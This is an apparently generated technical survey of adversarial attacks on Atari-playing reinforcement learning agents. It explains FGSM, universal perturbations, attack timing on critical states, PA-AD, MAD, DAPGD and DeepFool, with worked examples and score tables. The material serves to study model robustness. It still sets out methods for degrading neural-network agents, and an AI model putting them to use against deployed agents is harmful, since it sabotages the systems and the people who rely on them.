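# Universal adversarial perturbations against Atari-playing reinforcement learning agents

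## How an Atari agent chooses an action, and what lowering its confidence means

A universal adversarial perturbation is a small, fixed pattern of changes to pixel values. An attacker computes it once and adds it to every image a neural network receives, to make the network's output wrong for many of them. Researchers first built such patterns to attack networks that label photographs. They later used them against game-playing agents, programs that repeatedly look at the screen and choose a joystick action until the game ends. Most of the games come from the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. These games are a common test bed for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from a reward signal (here, changes in the game score) which actions bring more reward.

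The usual alternative is a per-input attack, which computes a new perturbation for every screen. Each perturbation is fitted to its screen, but the attacker has to compute it while the game is running. With a universal perturbation, the attacker only has to add a precomputed pattern to each screen, but the same pattern has to work on a screen full of enemies and on a nearly empty one. How much less effective this makes the attack depends on what one measures, because a perturbation may weaken the agent's preference for its usual action without changing the action, or may change the action without lowering the score.

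### From screen to state

An observation is an 84 × 84 grey image made from the console's picture, which has 210 × 160 pixels in 128 colours and changes sixty times a second. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), who introduced the Deep Q-Network (DQN) in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, judged the full picture too much raw data for the network. Their program turned each frame grey, shrank it to 110 × 84 pixels and cut out an 84 × 84 square that roughly covered the playing area. They needed a square because their graphics-card code accepted only square images. The later version of DQN, described in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), apparently squeezes the whole screen into the 84 × 84 square and so keeps the score display. The blogger danieltakeshi (2016), in *frame skipping and preprocessing for deep q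 networks on atari 2600 games*, worked this out from the source code of a reimplementation.

The agent picks an action on every fourth frame, and the emulator repeats that action in between, which leaves about fifteen decisions a second. The program also takes the pixel-by-pixel maximum of two successive frames. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, trace this step to the old hardware, on which games could draw an object on only every other frame because the slow phosphors of 1970s televisions hid the flicker.

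A single observation doesn't show motion. In a still picture of Breakout, the game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, nobody can tell whether the ball is rising or falling. So the program stacks the last four observations, and this stack is the state, the agent's actual input. It holds 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers and, according to *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), spans sixteen frames of the game.

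Successive states overlap. If the observations are x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, one state is (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) and the next is (x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅), so each observation is used in four decisions. An attacker who alters observations before they reach the agent changes each one once, and the altered version stays in the stack. An attacker who alters the whole state must also rewrite three observations that the agent has already stored. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*, object that attacks on the whole state amount to tampering with the agent's memory and, depending on the implementation, perturb the same observation several times, so that the total change can exceed the stated limit. Adding the same pattern to every observation as it arrives avoids both problems, and after four decisions the stack contains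 four copies of the pattern.

### From state to action

The network that takes the state as input is small by present standards. *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* (2022) lists the layers of the 2015 design. Three convolutional layers slide small filters across the picture (32 filters of 8 × 8 pixels, then 64 of 4 × 4, then 64 of 3 × 3). A layer of 512 units combines their results, and the last layer has one output for each joystick action, so one pass through the network scores every action. The games in the first DQN experiments had between 4 and 18 actions.

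What the scores mean depends on how the agent learned. In DQN each output is a Q-value, an estimate of the future reward that follows from taking that action in that state and playing well afterwards:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂, … are the future rewards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the later ones. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the reward just received plus γ times the best Q-value of the next state. During training, DQN counts every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1, so Q-values are not measured in game points.

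The Rainbow agent, introduced in *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017), is DQN with six improvements that other groups had proposed separately. Because of one of them, the network outputs a probability distribution for each action over 51 possible returns between −10 and 10. The means of these distributions serve as Q-values, and the agent ranks the actions by them. Each probability is an estimate of how likely a return is, not a measure of how strongly the agent favours the action.

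A2C and PPO learn that inclination directly. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, and A2C (advantage actor-critic) is its synchronous version. The A2C network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the state's value. Training makes an action more probable when it turned out better than that estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimization), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), trains the same kind of policy but discourages large changes in each update. Its objective gives no further benefit for a change once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, from its previous value.

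The agent's last step is to choose an action. DQN and Rainbow take the action with the highest Q-value, apart from some deliberate randomness (the 2015 evaluation of DQN replaced 5% of actions with random ones). A2C and PPO draw an action at random according to the probabilities they assign, though a tester can make them always take the most probable one. The agent's return is the score it has collected by the end of the episode.

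### Confidence and margin

Confidence, as used from here on, is the probability an agent gives to the action it would choose on the clean input. For A2C and PPO the number is there to read, and when the agent samples its actions it is a real frequency: at 55% confidence the agent takes that action in 55 of 100 visits to the state. For DQN and Rainbow someone has to manufacture it. The standard recipe is the softmax,

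p(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/T),

where the sum runs over all actions b and T is a positive number, the temperature.

DQN training does not fix the temperature T. Suppose an agent has two actions whose Q-values differ by 0.2. Its confidence is 55.0% at T = 1, 88.1% at T = 0.1 and 50.5% at T = 10, although the network, screen and chosen action are the same. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, set T to 1, while Hussenot and colleagues used 0.1 for some of their patterns. A ten-point fall in a Q-value agent's confidence therefore means little without the temperature, and figures computed at different temperatures are not comparable.

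An attacker uses the softmax because confidence changes smoothly as a pixel changes, so its derivative shows which way to push each pixel. The top action can't be used this way because a tiny change to a pixel almost always leaves it the same, which makes the derivative zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues used the softmax of the Q-values only to construct their attack, and the DQN agent under attack still took the action with the highest Q-value.

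A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest score, so its behaviour depends on the margin, the difference between the scores of the preferred action and the runner-up. The choice changes when the margin falls below zero. With two actions, confidence equals 1/(1 + exp(−margin/T)), where T is the softmax temperature, so confidence and margin determine each other. With more actions, confidence can fall while the margin stays the same. For example, Q-values of 1.0, 0.8 and −1.0 at T = 1 give a confidence of 51.2%. If a perturbation raises the third value to 0.7, confidence drops to 39.1%, but the margin is still 0.2 and the agent takes the same action.

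The same loss of confidence affects sampling and greedy agents differently. If an attack lowers the probability that a two-action agent gives its preferred action from 55.0% to 52.5%, a sampling agent takes that action slightly less often, while a greedy agent still takes it every time. If the probability falls further, to 47.5%, the greedy agent switches to the other action, while the sampling agent's chance of taking the original one has dropped by only another five percentage points. An attack that slightly lowers confidence in every state could therefore disturb a sampling agent throughout the game without changing any of a greedy agent's choices.

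### How large a perturbation may be

Any agent will fail if noise replaces its screen, so attacks have a budget that limits the size of the perturbation. The most common measure of size is the l∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel. With a budget of ε in this norm, the attacker can raise or lower each pixel's value by at most ε.

Interpreting a perturbation budget requires knowing the pixel scale. Some experimenters rescale grey values to run from 0 to 1, while others leave them between 0 and 255, so the same budget differs by a factor of 255 between the two scales. The smallest budget that Tekgul and Marchal (2021) highlight in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* is 0.01, which is 2.55 on the 0 to 255 scale. Hussenot and colleagues use the larger scale, so their ε = 1 is about 0.004 on the smaller one.

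The other common measure is the l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Huang and colleagues and Hussenot and colleagues also quote a per-pixel ε for this norm, but they limit the overall length of the perturbation to that of a pattern changing every pixel by ε. For d pixels this length is ε√d. An 84 × 84 observation has √d = 84, so ε = 1 grey level allows an l2 length of 84. The attacker can change every pixel by 1, a patch of 7 × 7 pixels by 12 each, or one pixel by 84. Every pattern within the l∞ limit is also within the l2 limit for the same ε, and so are many others. Quoting ε per pixel can therefore mislead, because the same value is a looser limit in l2 than in l∞.

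A screen may be unable to display a perturbation with a very small budget. Ordinary digital images store whole grey levels, so they discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Huang and colleagues also tried ε = 0.001, which is a quarter of a grey level. That perturbation works only if the attacker can write decimal fractions into the network's input, because rounding the image to whole levels removes it. At ε = 0.01, two whole levels survive. Hussenot and colleagues clip the attacked image to the range 0 to 255, so a pattern that darkens a pixel has no effect where the pixel is already black.

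### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues found a way to choose a perturbation under an l∞ limit ε with little computation. Their argument starts with a function much simpler than a network, a weighted sum of the inputs, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Adding ε to each input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from each input with a negative weight raises the output as much as the limit allows, by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For an Atari state with n = 28,224 and ε = 0.01, that increase is 282 times the average absolute weight, although no pixel changes by more than a hundredth of its range. Random noise of the same size changes the output far less, because its contributions mostly cancel. If the weights are of similar size, a typical random pattern of ±0.01 shifts the output by about 1.7 times the average absolute weight.

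A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to a given input it behaves approximately like one, and the gradient supplies the weights. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the input, θ is the network's weights, y is the label, J is the cost function and ∇ₓJ is how fast J rises with each pixel. Game screens don't come with correct labels, so Huang and colleagues use the agent's own top action as y. J is then the negative logarithm of the agent's confidence in that action, so raising J lowers the confidence. The attacker runs the state through the network to find the top action, computes the gradient of J with respect to the pixels, multiplies the signs of the gradient by ε and adds the result to the state. For an l2 budget, the attacker uses the gradient itself, scaled to length ε√d, instead of its signs. Both versions are white-box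 attacks, which require access to the network.

The attack just described is untargeted, meaning it tries to make the agent's own choice less probable without specifying which action should replace it. A targeted attack sets y to an action the attacker picks and moves the pixels in the opposite direction to make that action more probable.

FGSM is exact for logistic regression, which converts a single weighted sum into a probability. It is only an approximation for a deep network, because the gradient may change when pixels shift by a few grey levels. Attackers with more time take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

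### One pattern or one for each input

Let s₁, …, sₙ be recorded inputs, and let L be a loss that grows as the agent moves away from the choice it made on the clean input. The two attacks then solve these problems:

- Per-input: for each sᵢ separately, find the δᵢ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε that maximises L(sᵢ + δᵢ).
- Universal: find the single δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that maximises the mean of L(s₁ + δ), …, L(sₙ + δ).

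*CIVA* (2026), a paper on attacks against newer agents, states the universal problem in this form, taking the mean over a stored set of clean observations. Its training procedure extends FGSM to many inputs. It averages the gradient over a batch, takes a small step along the gradient's signs, clips the pattern to stay within the budget, and repeats with the next batch. Hussenot and colleagues use a one-step version that sums the gradients from a recorded episode and multiplies the sign of the sum by ε.

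For the same loss, inputs and budget, the best universal pattern can never beat the best per-input ones:

max over δ of mean L(sᵢ + δ) ≤ mean of (max over δᵢ of L(sᵢ + δᵢ)).

The bound holds because the universal δ is itself a candidate for each δᵢ, so on each input it does at most as well as the best δᵢ. Averaging over the inputs preserves the inequality. The two sides are equal only if one pattern is optimal for every input. If L is 1 when the choice changes and 0 otherwise, its mean is the fooling rate, the share of inputs on which the choice changes, so the bound applies to that too. But the bound compares true optima, and one step of FGSM seldom finds the optimum, so a universal pattern refined over thousands of steps may well beat the one FGSM finds.

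An example with two pixels and two actions shows how the loss arises. States A and B both have a margin of 0.2. The margin changes with the two pixels at rates (2, −1) in A and (1, 2) in B. The budget is ε = 0.1 in the l∞ norm, the margins are taken to be exactly linear, and T = 1.

A per-input attack on A lowers the first pixel by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, which reduces the margin by 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. On B, it lowers both pixels by 0.1, which reduces the margin by 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3. The rates for A and B sum to (3, 1), so the universal attack lowers both pixels on both inputs. This still reduces B's margin by 0.3, but it reduces A's by only 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.1, because lowering the second pixel raises A's margin.

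| | Clean | Per-input step | Universal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation in A | none | (−0.1, +0.1) | (−0.1, −0.1) |
| Margin in A | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Confidence in A | 55.0% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Perturbation in B | none | (−0.1, −0.1) | (−0.1, −0.1) |
| Margin in B | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Confidence in B | 55.0% | 47.5% | 47.5% |

The per-input attack lowers the margin by 0.3 on average, and the universal attack lowers it by 0.2. The whole difference comes from the second pixel, where the two states need opposite changes. A greedy agent changes its action in both states under the per-input attack but only in state B under the universal one. The attacks differ less for a sampling agent, whose average confidence drops from 55.0% to 47.5% under the per-input attack and to 50.0% under the universal one.

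At ε = 0.1, no single pattern flips the chosen action in both states. The smallest budget at which one pattern brings both margins down to zero is 0.12, with the pattern (−0.12, −0.04), whereas per-input attacks need only 0.067. The sign step would not find that pattern. At a budget of 0.13, (−0.13, −0.05) flips both choices, but the sign step gives (−0.13, −0.13), which maximises the average fall in the margin and leaves A unflipped. The best pattern for average loss is therefore not always the best for fooling rate.

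Temperature also matters more for a universal pattern than for a per-input attack. With two actions, the gradient of FGSM's loss is the negative of the margin's gradient, multiplied by (1 − confidence)/T. A per-input attack keeps only the gradient's signs, so this factor has no effect. When gradients are summed over many states, the factor sets each state's weight. At T = 1, a state with margin 0.2 has about four times the weight of a state with margin 2. At T = 0.1, it has tens of millions of times the weight, so states in which the agent has a clear preference have almost no effect on the pattern.

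The inequality is about loss on a fixed list of inputs, but a game has no fixed list. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, stress that each action influences what the agent observes next, and they judge an attack by how much it reduces the agent's reward. In their Pong example, a wrong move while the ball is far off does no harm, but the same move just before the ball arrives loses the point. Suppose A is a moment of the first kind and B is one of the second. The universal step, which flips only B, then loses the agent as many points as the per-input attack, which flips both. It could even lose the agent more, because the per-input attack's flip in A moves the paddle and the game continues from a different position, so the agent may never reach B.

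## A new perturbation for every frame: the attacks used as the yardstick

Universal perturbations are usually compared with the attack that Huang and colleagues ran in 2017, which computes a new FGSM perturbation for every state. They attacked agents in four games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) trained with DQN, A3C or TRPO (trust region policy optimization, the predecessor of PPO). All the agents had the same network design, so differences in how well they withstood the attack come from the training or from how the agent picks its action. The samples were small. For each game and algorithm, the researchers trained five agents from different random starting weights and kept at most three, dropping any that scored too far below the best. That left one agent for A3C in Seaquest. Each return is an average over ten episodes.

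### What FGSM did to the scores

The attack cut the return by half or more in many cases with an l∞ budget of 0.001 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale. Rounding pixels to whole grey levels would erase a change that small.

Huang and colleagues plotted their returns as curves, but *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) gives exact figures, averaged over 1,000 episodes, for an attack with the same aim of lowering the agent's confidence in its best action. In Pong, the return is the agent's points minus its opponent's and runs from −21 to 21. The attack reduced the DQN agent's return from 21 to −10 at ε = 0.0002 and the A2C agent's from 20 to −4 at ε = 0.0005.

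DQN agents were the most fragile in the 2017 experiments, especially under l∞ perturbations in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, while TRPO and A3C agents were more robust. Sun and colleagues later found a similar gap in Tutankham, where their DQN agent lost 87% of its return at ε = 0.00075 and their A2C agent lost 46% at the larger budget of 0.001. Part of the gap in the 2017 results may come from how the agents choose actions rather than from what their networks learned, because DQN acts greedily while TRPO and A3C sample their actions. Huang and colleagues didn't separate the two explanations.

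They also compared the l∞ and l2 norms with l1, the sum of the absolute changes, which they limited to ε times the number of inputs. For a state of 28,224 numbers and ε = 0.001, the limit is about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white, or seven in each of the four observations. The attacker uses it on the pixels with the steepest gradients and changes each as much as possible. For the same ε, the l1 attack did the most damage, but its limit is also the loosest of the three, which makes the result less surprising.

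The best-known picture in the paper shows the l1 attack on a DQN agent playing Pong. On the clean screen, the agent chooses a good move. FGSM adds a small "fake" ball lower on the screen than the real one, and the agent misses the real ball and loses the point. An l∞ perturbation of the same scene also makes the agent lose the point, though nobody could see it. The fake ball works because of where it lies relative to the real ball at that moment. A fake ball at a fixed spot would be in the right place only now and then, so the attacker gains by computing a new perturbation for each frame.

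Huang and colleagues then tested an attacker without access to the agent's network. The attacker trained its own agent on the same game, computed perturbations on that agent and added them to the victim's input. The attack was weaker when both agents had learned with the same algorithm from different starting weights, and weaker still when the algorithms also differed. In most games it still lowered the return significantly, especially at larger budgets. The l1 attacks weakened least. For most combinations of game and algorithm, perturbations computed on an agent trained by another algorithm did nearly as much damage as those computed on the victim itself. One possible explanation is that different agents all attend to the ball, but the experiment doesn't test this.

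### Random noise as a control

A drop in score means little unless random noise of the same size has little effect on the agent. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, tested this on an A3C agent that played Pong from 42 × 42 greyscale frames. They drew the noise for each pixel uniformly between 0 and a maximum β. The agent played almost as well at β = 0.02 as it did without noise, but played badly at 0.05. FGSM, which they tried at 0.001 and 0.005, succeeded at budgets far below that. So the direction of the perturbation matters much more than its size. The two scales do not match exactly, because noise between 0 and β can only brighten the picture, while FGSM can also darken it.

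Sun and colleagues' experiments use a tighter control, because the random noise has the same l∞ budget as every attack. The noise left the DQN agent's Pong score at 21 and lowered its Boxing score only from 96 to 95. The largest drop, from 10,650 to 8,177, was in Seaquest, where scores vary by more than 2,000 points between episodes anyway.

Kos and Song also mapped which action the agent takes as the picture moves away from the original, along the FGSM direction and along a random one. The regions belonging to different actions were small and scattered. Pong offers six joystick actions but only three effects (up, down and stay), and the map stayed fragmented after they merged actions with the same effect. A fooling rate that counts all six actions separately will still include some changes of action that make no difference in the game.

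### Choosing the moment

Attacking every frame is wasteful if most frames don't matter. Kos and Song first perturbed only every tenth frame, at ε = 0.001, and the attack was weak. They then perturbed a frame only when the agent's value estimate for the clean frame exceeded 1.4, which tends to happen when the agent is about to score. This did much more harm, with about 120 perturbations per episode against 125 for the fixed schedule.

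In a third schedule, which matters more for universal patterns, the attacker computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the nine frames in between. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame, so a perturbation fitted to one screen still worked on the next nine. Those nine screens look much like the first, though, so the result doesn't show whether one pattern would work for a whole game.

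Lin and colleagues timed their attack by how strongly the agent prefers one action. Their measure is

c(s) = max_a π(s, a) − min_a π(s, a),

where π(s, a) is the probability the agent gives to action a. For DQN they used the softmax of the Q-values at temperature 1. The attacker strikes only when c(s) reaches a threshold β. If all actions are equally likely, c is 0 and the agent presumably has nothing to lose; if one action towers over another, c is close to 1 and a wrong move is likely to be costly. States of this second kind became known as critical states.

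The perturbations came from an optimisation method by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for a small change that produces a chosen output. Here that output was the agent's least preferred action, and the search stopped once no pixel changed by more than 0.007, just under two grey levels. This target suits c, the measure used to time the attack. If three actions have probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, c is 0.47, but swapping the first two might not harm the agent. Only a push towards the third is sure to go against its preference. An untargeted attack timed by c will often end at the runner-up instead.

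Across five games (Ms. Pacman, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command), attacking about a quarter of the time steps lowered the return as much as attacking all of them. That figure is an average of the lowest attack rates that had this effect, which Lin and colleagues found by trying many thresholds. An attacker who has to fix β beforehand may need to attack more often. The attacker must also still watch the whole game, since computing c(s) requires a pass through the network at every step. DQN was again more vulnerable than A3C in most games, but not in Pong, one of the games where Huang and colleagues had found DQN especially weak. The two groups used different attacks and trained agents, so the ranking of algorithms is not reliable for any single game.

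*Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) took the idea much further. Its attack changed a frame only when the agent's action probabilities had low entropy, meaning that they were concentrated on few actions. The attacker could query the agent but had no access to its weights, and used a genetic algorithm to search for the pixel to change, with up to 400 trials per frame. In Breakout, changing one pixel in about six of an average 535 frames cut a DQN agent's return from 224 to 13.7. That pixel could take any grey value, so the attack is small in the number of pixels and frames but not in the l∞ norm. When Qu, Sun and colleagues started the search from the solution for the previously attacked frame, that solution sometimes worked unchanged, which fits what Kos and Song saw with their reused perturbations.

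Tekgul and Marchal also use critical states in their work on universal patterns, but to compute the pattern rather than to decide when to apply it. They identify these states by the variance of the action probabilities, instead of Lin and colleagues' difference, and keep the recorded states in which this variance is at least average.

### What the attacker needs while the game runs

When the agent is about to act on the state (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄), an attacker using FGSM has to wait for x₄, since the gradient depends on all four observations, and then run one forward and one backward pass through the network before the agent decides. Tekgul and Marchal put earlier attacks at about 1.8 milliseconds, against 0.027 milliseconds for adding a finished pattern, so speed is not the main obstacle for a single step of FGSM. It is a greater obstacle for methods that solve an optimisation problem for each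 state, such as Lin and colleagues' method.

Hussenot and colleagues object to the more awkward requirement, that the attacker have write access to the three observations already in the agent's memory. The FGSM perturbation has a separate part for each observation in the stack and changes at every step, so each observation is altered in four different ways while it is in the stack.

Tekgul and Marchal reject this assumption. In their model the attacker can read the agent's memory but not write to it, because anyone who could write to it could ruin the agent's play by overwriting the frames, without needing subtle perturbations. This is a fair objection to whole-state FGSM as a threat, but it matters less when FGSM is a benchmark for how much a perturbation of a given size can affect the agent. Still, comparing whole-state FGSM with one pattern added to each arriving frame means comparing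 attackers with different powers. If the per-input attacker could alter only x₄, with the other three observations already fixed, it would control a quarter of the input and would presumably do less damage. Kos and Song's attack avoids this problem because their network took one frame at a time.

The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) estimates that computing a universal pattern takes tens to thousands of forward and backward passes before play and none during it. It describes these patterns as less effective than per-input attacks because they aren't fitted to each observation. This is true of the best possible attacks of each kind, but the per-input attacks of 2017 were far from the best possible.

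### Stronger attackers since 2017

The simplest improvement on FGSM is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats a small FGSM step and pulls the result back inside the budget each time. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, ran ten such steps against DQN agents with a budget of 1/255, or one grey level, which a screen can display. The return fell from 21 to −21 in Pong, from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in Bank Heist.

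The same paper introduced the maximal action difference attack (MAD). Instead of lowering the probability of the best action, MAD makes the whole set of action probabilities as different as possible from the clean one. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for discrete actions

D(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a | s) · log[π(a | s) / π(a | s′)],

where s′ is the perturbed state. At s′ = s the divergence is at its minimum of zero and so is its gradient, which leaves a plain gradient step with no direction to follow. Zhang and colleagues get round this by adding random noise to the steps. Their justification is a theorem: if no allowed perturbation changes the action probabilities much, the agent's loss of reward has an upper limit. The reverse does not follow, and a large change in the probabilities may cost the agent little.

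Zhang and colleagues designed MAD for robots with continuous movements, and it was rather weak on Atari. Sun and colleagues tested it on seven games with DQN and six with A2C, and in twelve of the thirteen cases it lowered the return less than the attack on the agent's best action did. One reason may be that MAD favors the perturbation with the largest divergence, even if it makes the agent surer of the action it already prefers. For example, if an agent gives two actions probabilities of 55% and 45%, shifting them to 40% and 60% reverses its preference and gives a divergence of 0.046. Shifting them to 75% and 25% strengthens its preference but gives a divergence of 0.094, so MAD would choose this second perturbation if both were within budget.

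*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) had proposed a different attack, which raises the probability of the action with the lowest Q-value. In Sun and colleagues' tests on DQN, it beat the attack on the best action only in Road Runner. Perturbations this small probably often can't make the agent choose the worst action.

All these attacks treat each step on its own. Sun and colleagues call them "myopic" because they keep the agent from its best action now, while a cleverer attacker might let it play on for a while and steer it into a trap. Their own attack, PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), has two parts, a director and an actor. The director is itself a reinforcement learning agent. It observes the state and, against a greedy victim, chooses the action the victim should take next. The actor, which does no learning, uses the victim's gradients to find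 a perturbation within the budget that puts the chosen action ahead of all others. The director's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed, so over many games it learns which wrong moves do lasting damage. Against a sampling victim, the director instead chooses a direction in which to shift the action probabilities.

The division keeps the learning problem small, because the director chooses among at most 18 actions rather than among perturbations of 28,224 numbers. An earlier learned attacker, SA-RL, chose the pixel changes directly. After the same number of training steps, it had hardly lowered the DQN agent's score in Pong, which was still 20. Sun and colleagues prove that the best possible director yields the strongest attack within the budget. The proof assumes that the actor solves its own problem exactly, but gradient steps on a deep network only approximate the solution.

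Some of the returns they measured, with budgets in the l∞ norm on the 0 to 1 scale:

| Agent and game | ε | No attack | Random noise | Lower the best action | MAD | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 15 | −21 |
| DQN, Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 22 | 9 |
| DQN, Road Runner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 36,074 | 0 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | 20 | −4 | 18 | −13 |
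| A2C, Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 355 | 86 | 304 | 44 |
| A2C, Seaquest | 0.005 | 1,752 | 1,752 | 356 | 46 | 4 |

With a budget of 0.0002, PA-AD makes a perfect Pong player lose every point without changing any pixel by more than a twentieth of a grey level. Eleven of the thirteen budgets in these tests are below half a grey level, so rounding to whole grey levels would erase the changes. The results are therefore little evidence about an attacker who can only change what appears on a screen. PA-AD needs everything FGSM needs during play, plus a long period of practice games against the victim.

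DAPGD (distribution-aware projected gradient descent) returns to the idea behind MAD with a different measure. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, maximise the Bhattacharyya distance, which for discrete actions is

−log Σ_a √(π(a | s) · π(a | s′)).

The sum measures how much the two sets of probabilities overlap. When they are identical, the sum is 1 and the distance is zero, and the distance grows as the overlap shrinks. Duan and colleagues argue that an attack on one sampled action leaves a robot free to pick a neighbouring movement that is nearly as good, so the attacker has to shift the whole distribution. They tested this with TRPO agents on three simulated driving tasks, not on Atari. In the button-pressing task, their attack lowered the average reward from 9.15 to 5.38, while the best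 of the seven older attacks lowered it to 6.55. The argument is weaker for a joystick with a handful of separate actions. In the two-action example above, the perturbation that strengthens the agent's preference scores higher under this distance, as it does under MAD's.

*CIVA* adapts DAPGD to discrete actions for a comparison that includes Pong and a newer agent, DreamerV3. Its pseudocode starts with a perturbation of exactly zero, where the gradient of the distance is also zero, whereas Duan and colleagues start with a little random noise. As written, the adapted attack could change the perturbation only if there were rounding errors or randomness inside the agent.

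*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent two-stage attack by You and colleagues. The attack first finds a deceptive policy, then perturbs the observations so that the victim's action probabilities match that policy's as closely as possible.

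## One perturbation for a whole set of photographs: where the method came from

Kos and Song's attacker could reuse a perturbation on the next nine frames, but those frames looked much like the first. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one faint pattern can make a network misclassify most photographs in a set, even when they show things as different as a whale, a wardrobe and a street. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. The attacked networks output a score for each category and choose the highest, much as DQN chooses an action.

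They look for a pattern v that meets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ε and P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here k(x) is the label the network gives to photograph x, and 1 − δ is the fooling rate the attacker wants. The second condition uses the network's own label, whether or not it is correct, so it can also apply to game screens.

### The algorithm

The algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of photographs:

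1. Add the current pattern v to the next photograph. If the label changes, skip to the following photograph.
2. If it doesn't, find the smallest further change Δv that makes the network change its label for x + v.
3. Add Δv to the pattern and cut the result back to the budget (by clipping each pixel, if the limit is l∞).
4. After the last photograph, measure the fooling rate over the whole set. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise go through the set again.

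Step 2 uses a method that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) had introduced in *DeepFool*. A photograph sits inside a region where the network gives one label, and the region ends wherever another label's score catches up. DeepFool treats each of these boundaries as flat. For every other label k, let m_k be the current label's lead over k and g_k the gradient of that lead. The boundary with k is then m_k/‖g_k‖ away, in l2 length. DeepFool picks the label l with the nearest boundary and steps straight towards it:

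r = −(m_l / ‖g_l‖²) · g_l.

Real boundaries are not flat, so DeepFool recomputes the gradients and steps again until the label changes, then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. The nearest boundary may not belong to the label with the second-highest score. A label whose score trails by 0.5 is 0.5 away if the gradient of that gap has length 1, while a label that trails by 1.0 is only 0.2 away if the gradient has length 5.

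The two-pixel inputs A and B from the earlier example illustrate the algorithm. Both have a margin of 0.2, which changes with the pixels at rates (2, −1) in A and (1, 2) in B. The l∞ budget is 0.13. The pattern starts blank and doesn't fool A, so DeepFool computes the step −(0.2/5) · (2, −1) = (−0.08, 0.04), where 5 is 2² + 1². With the extra 2% this becomes (−0.0816, 0.0408), which lowers A's margin to −0.004. B's margin is still 0.2, so DeepFool computes a second step for B, which is (−0.0408, −0.0816) with the extra 2%. Adding the two steps gives the pattern (−0.1224, −0.0408), which is within the budget and puts both margins at −0.004. The single sign step flipped only B at the same budget.

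At a budget of 0.1, the sign step does better than the algorithm. Clipping holds the first pixel at −0.1. After that, each of the algorithm's steps for A raises the second pixel and each step for B lowers it again, so that pixel moves between about −0.038 and −0.048 indefinitely and neither input's label changes. The sign step gives (−0.1, −0.1), which at least flips B. The algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the best pattern, which matters when interpreting its results.

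### How many photographs one pattern fools

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed patterns from 10,000 photographs and tested them on 50,000 others. The l∞ budget was 10 grey levels out of 255, or 0.039 on the 0 to 1 scale, several times the budgets in most of the Atari experiments so far. The l2 budget was 2,000, about 4% of the l2 norm of an average photograph.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, later attacked most of the same networks with the same l∞ budget and the same number of photographs. They used gradient steps on the average loss. Before each step, they slightly adjusted the network's weights and the photographs so that the network assigned its labels higher confidence. They thus optimized the pattern against harder cases.

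| Network | 2016, l2 | 2016, l∞ | 2025, l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 97.2% (on the near-identical AlexNet) |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | not tested |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 98.4% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 92.9% |

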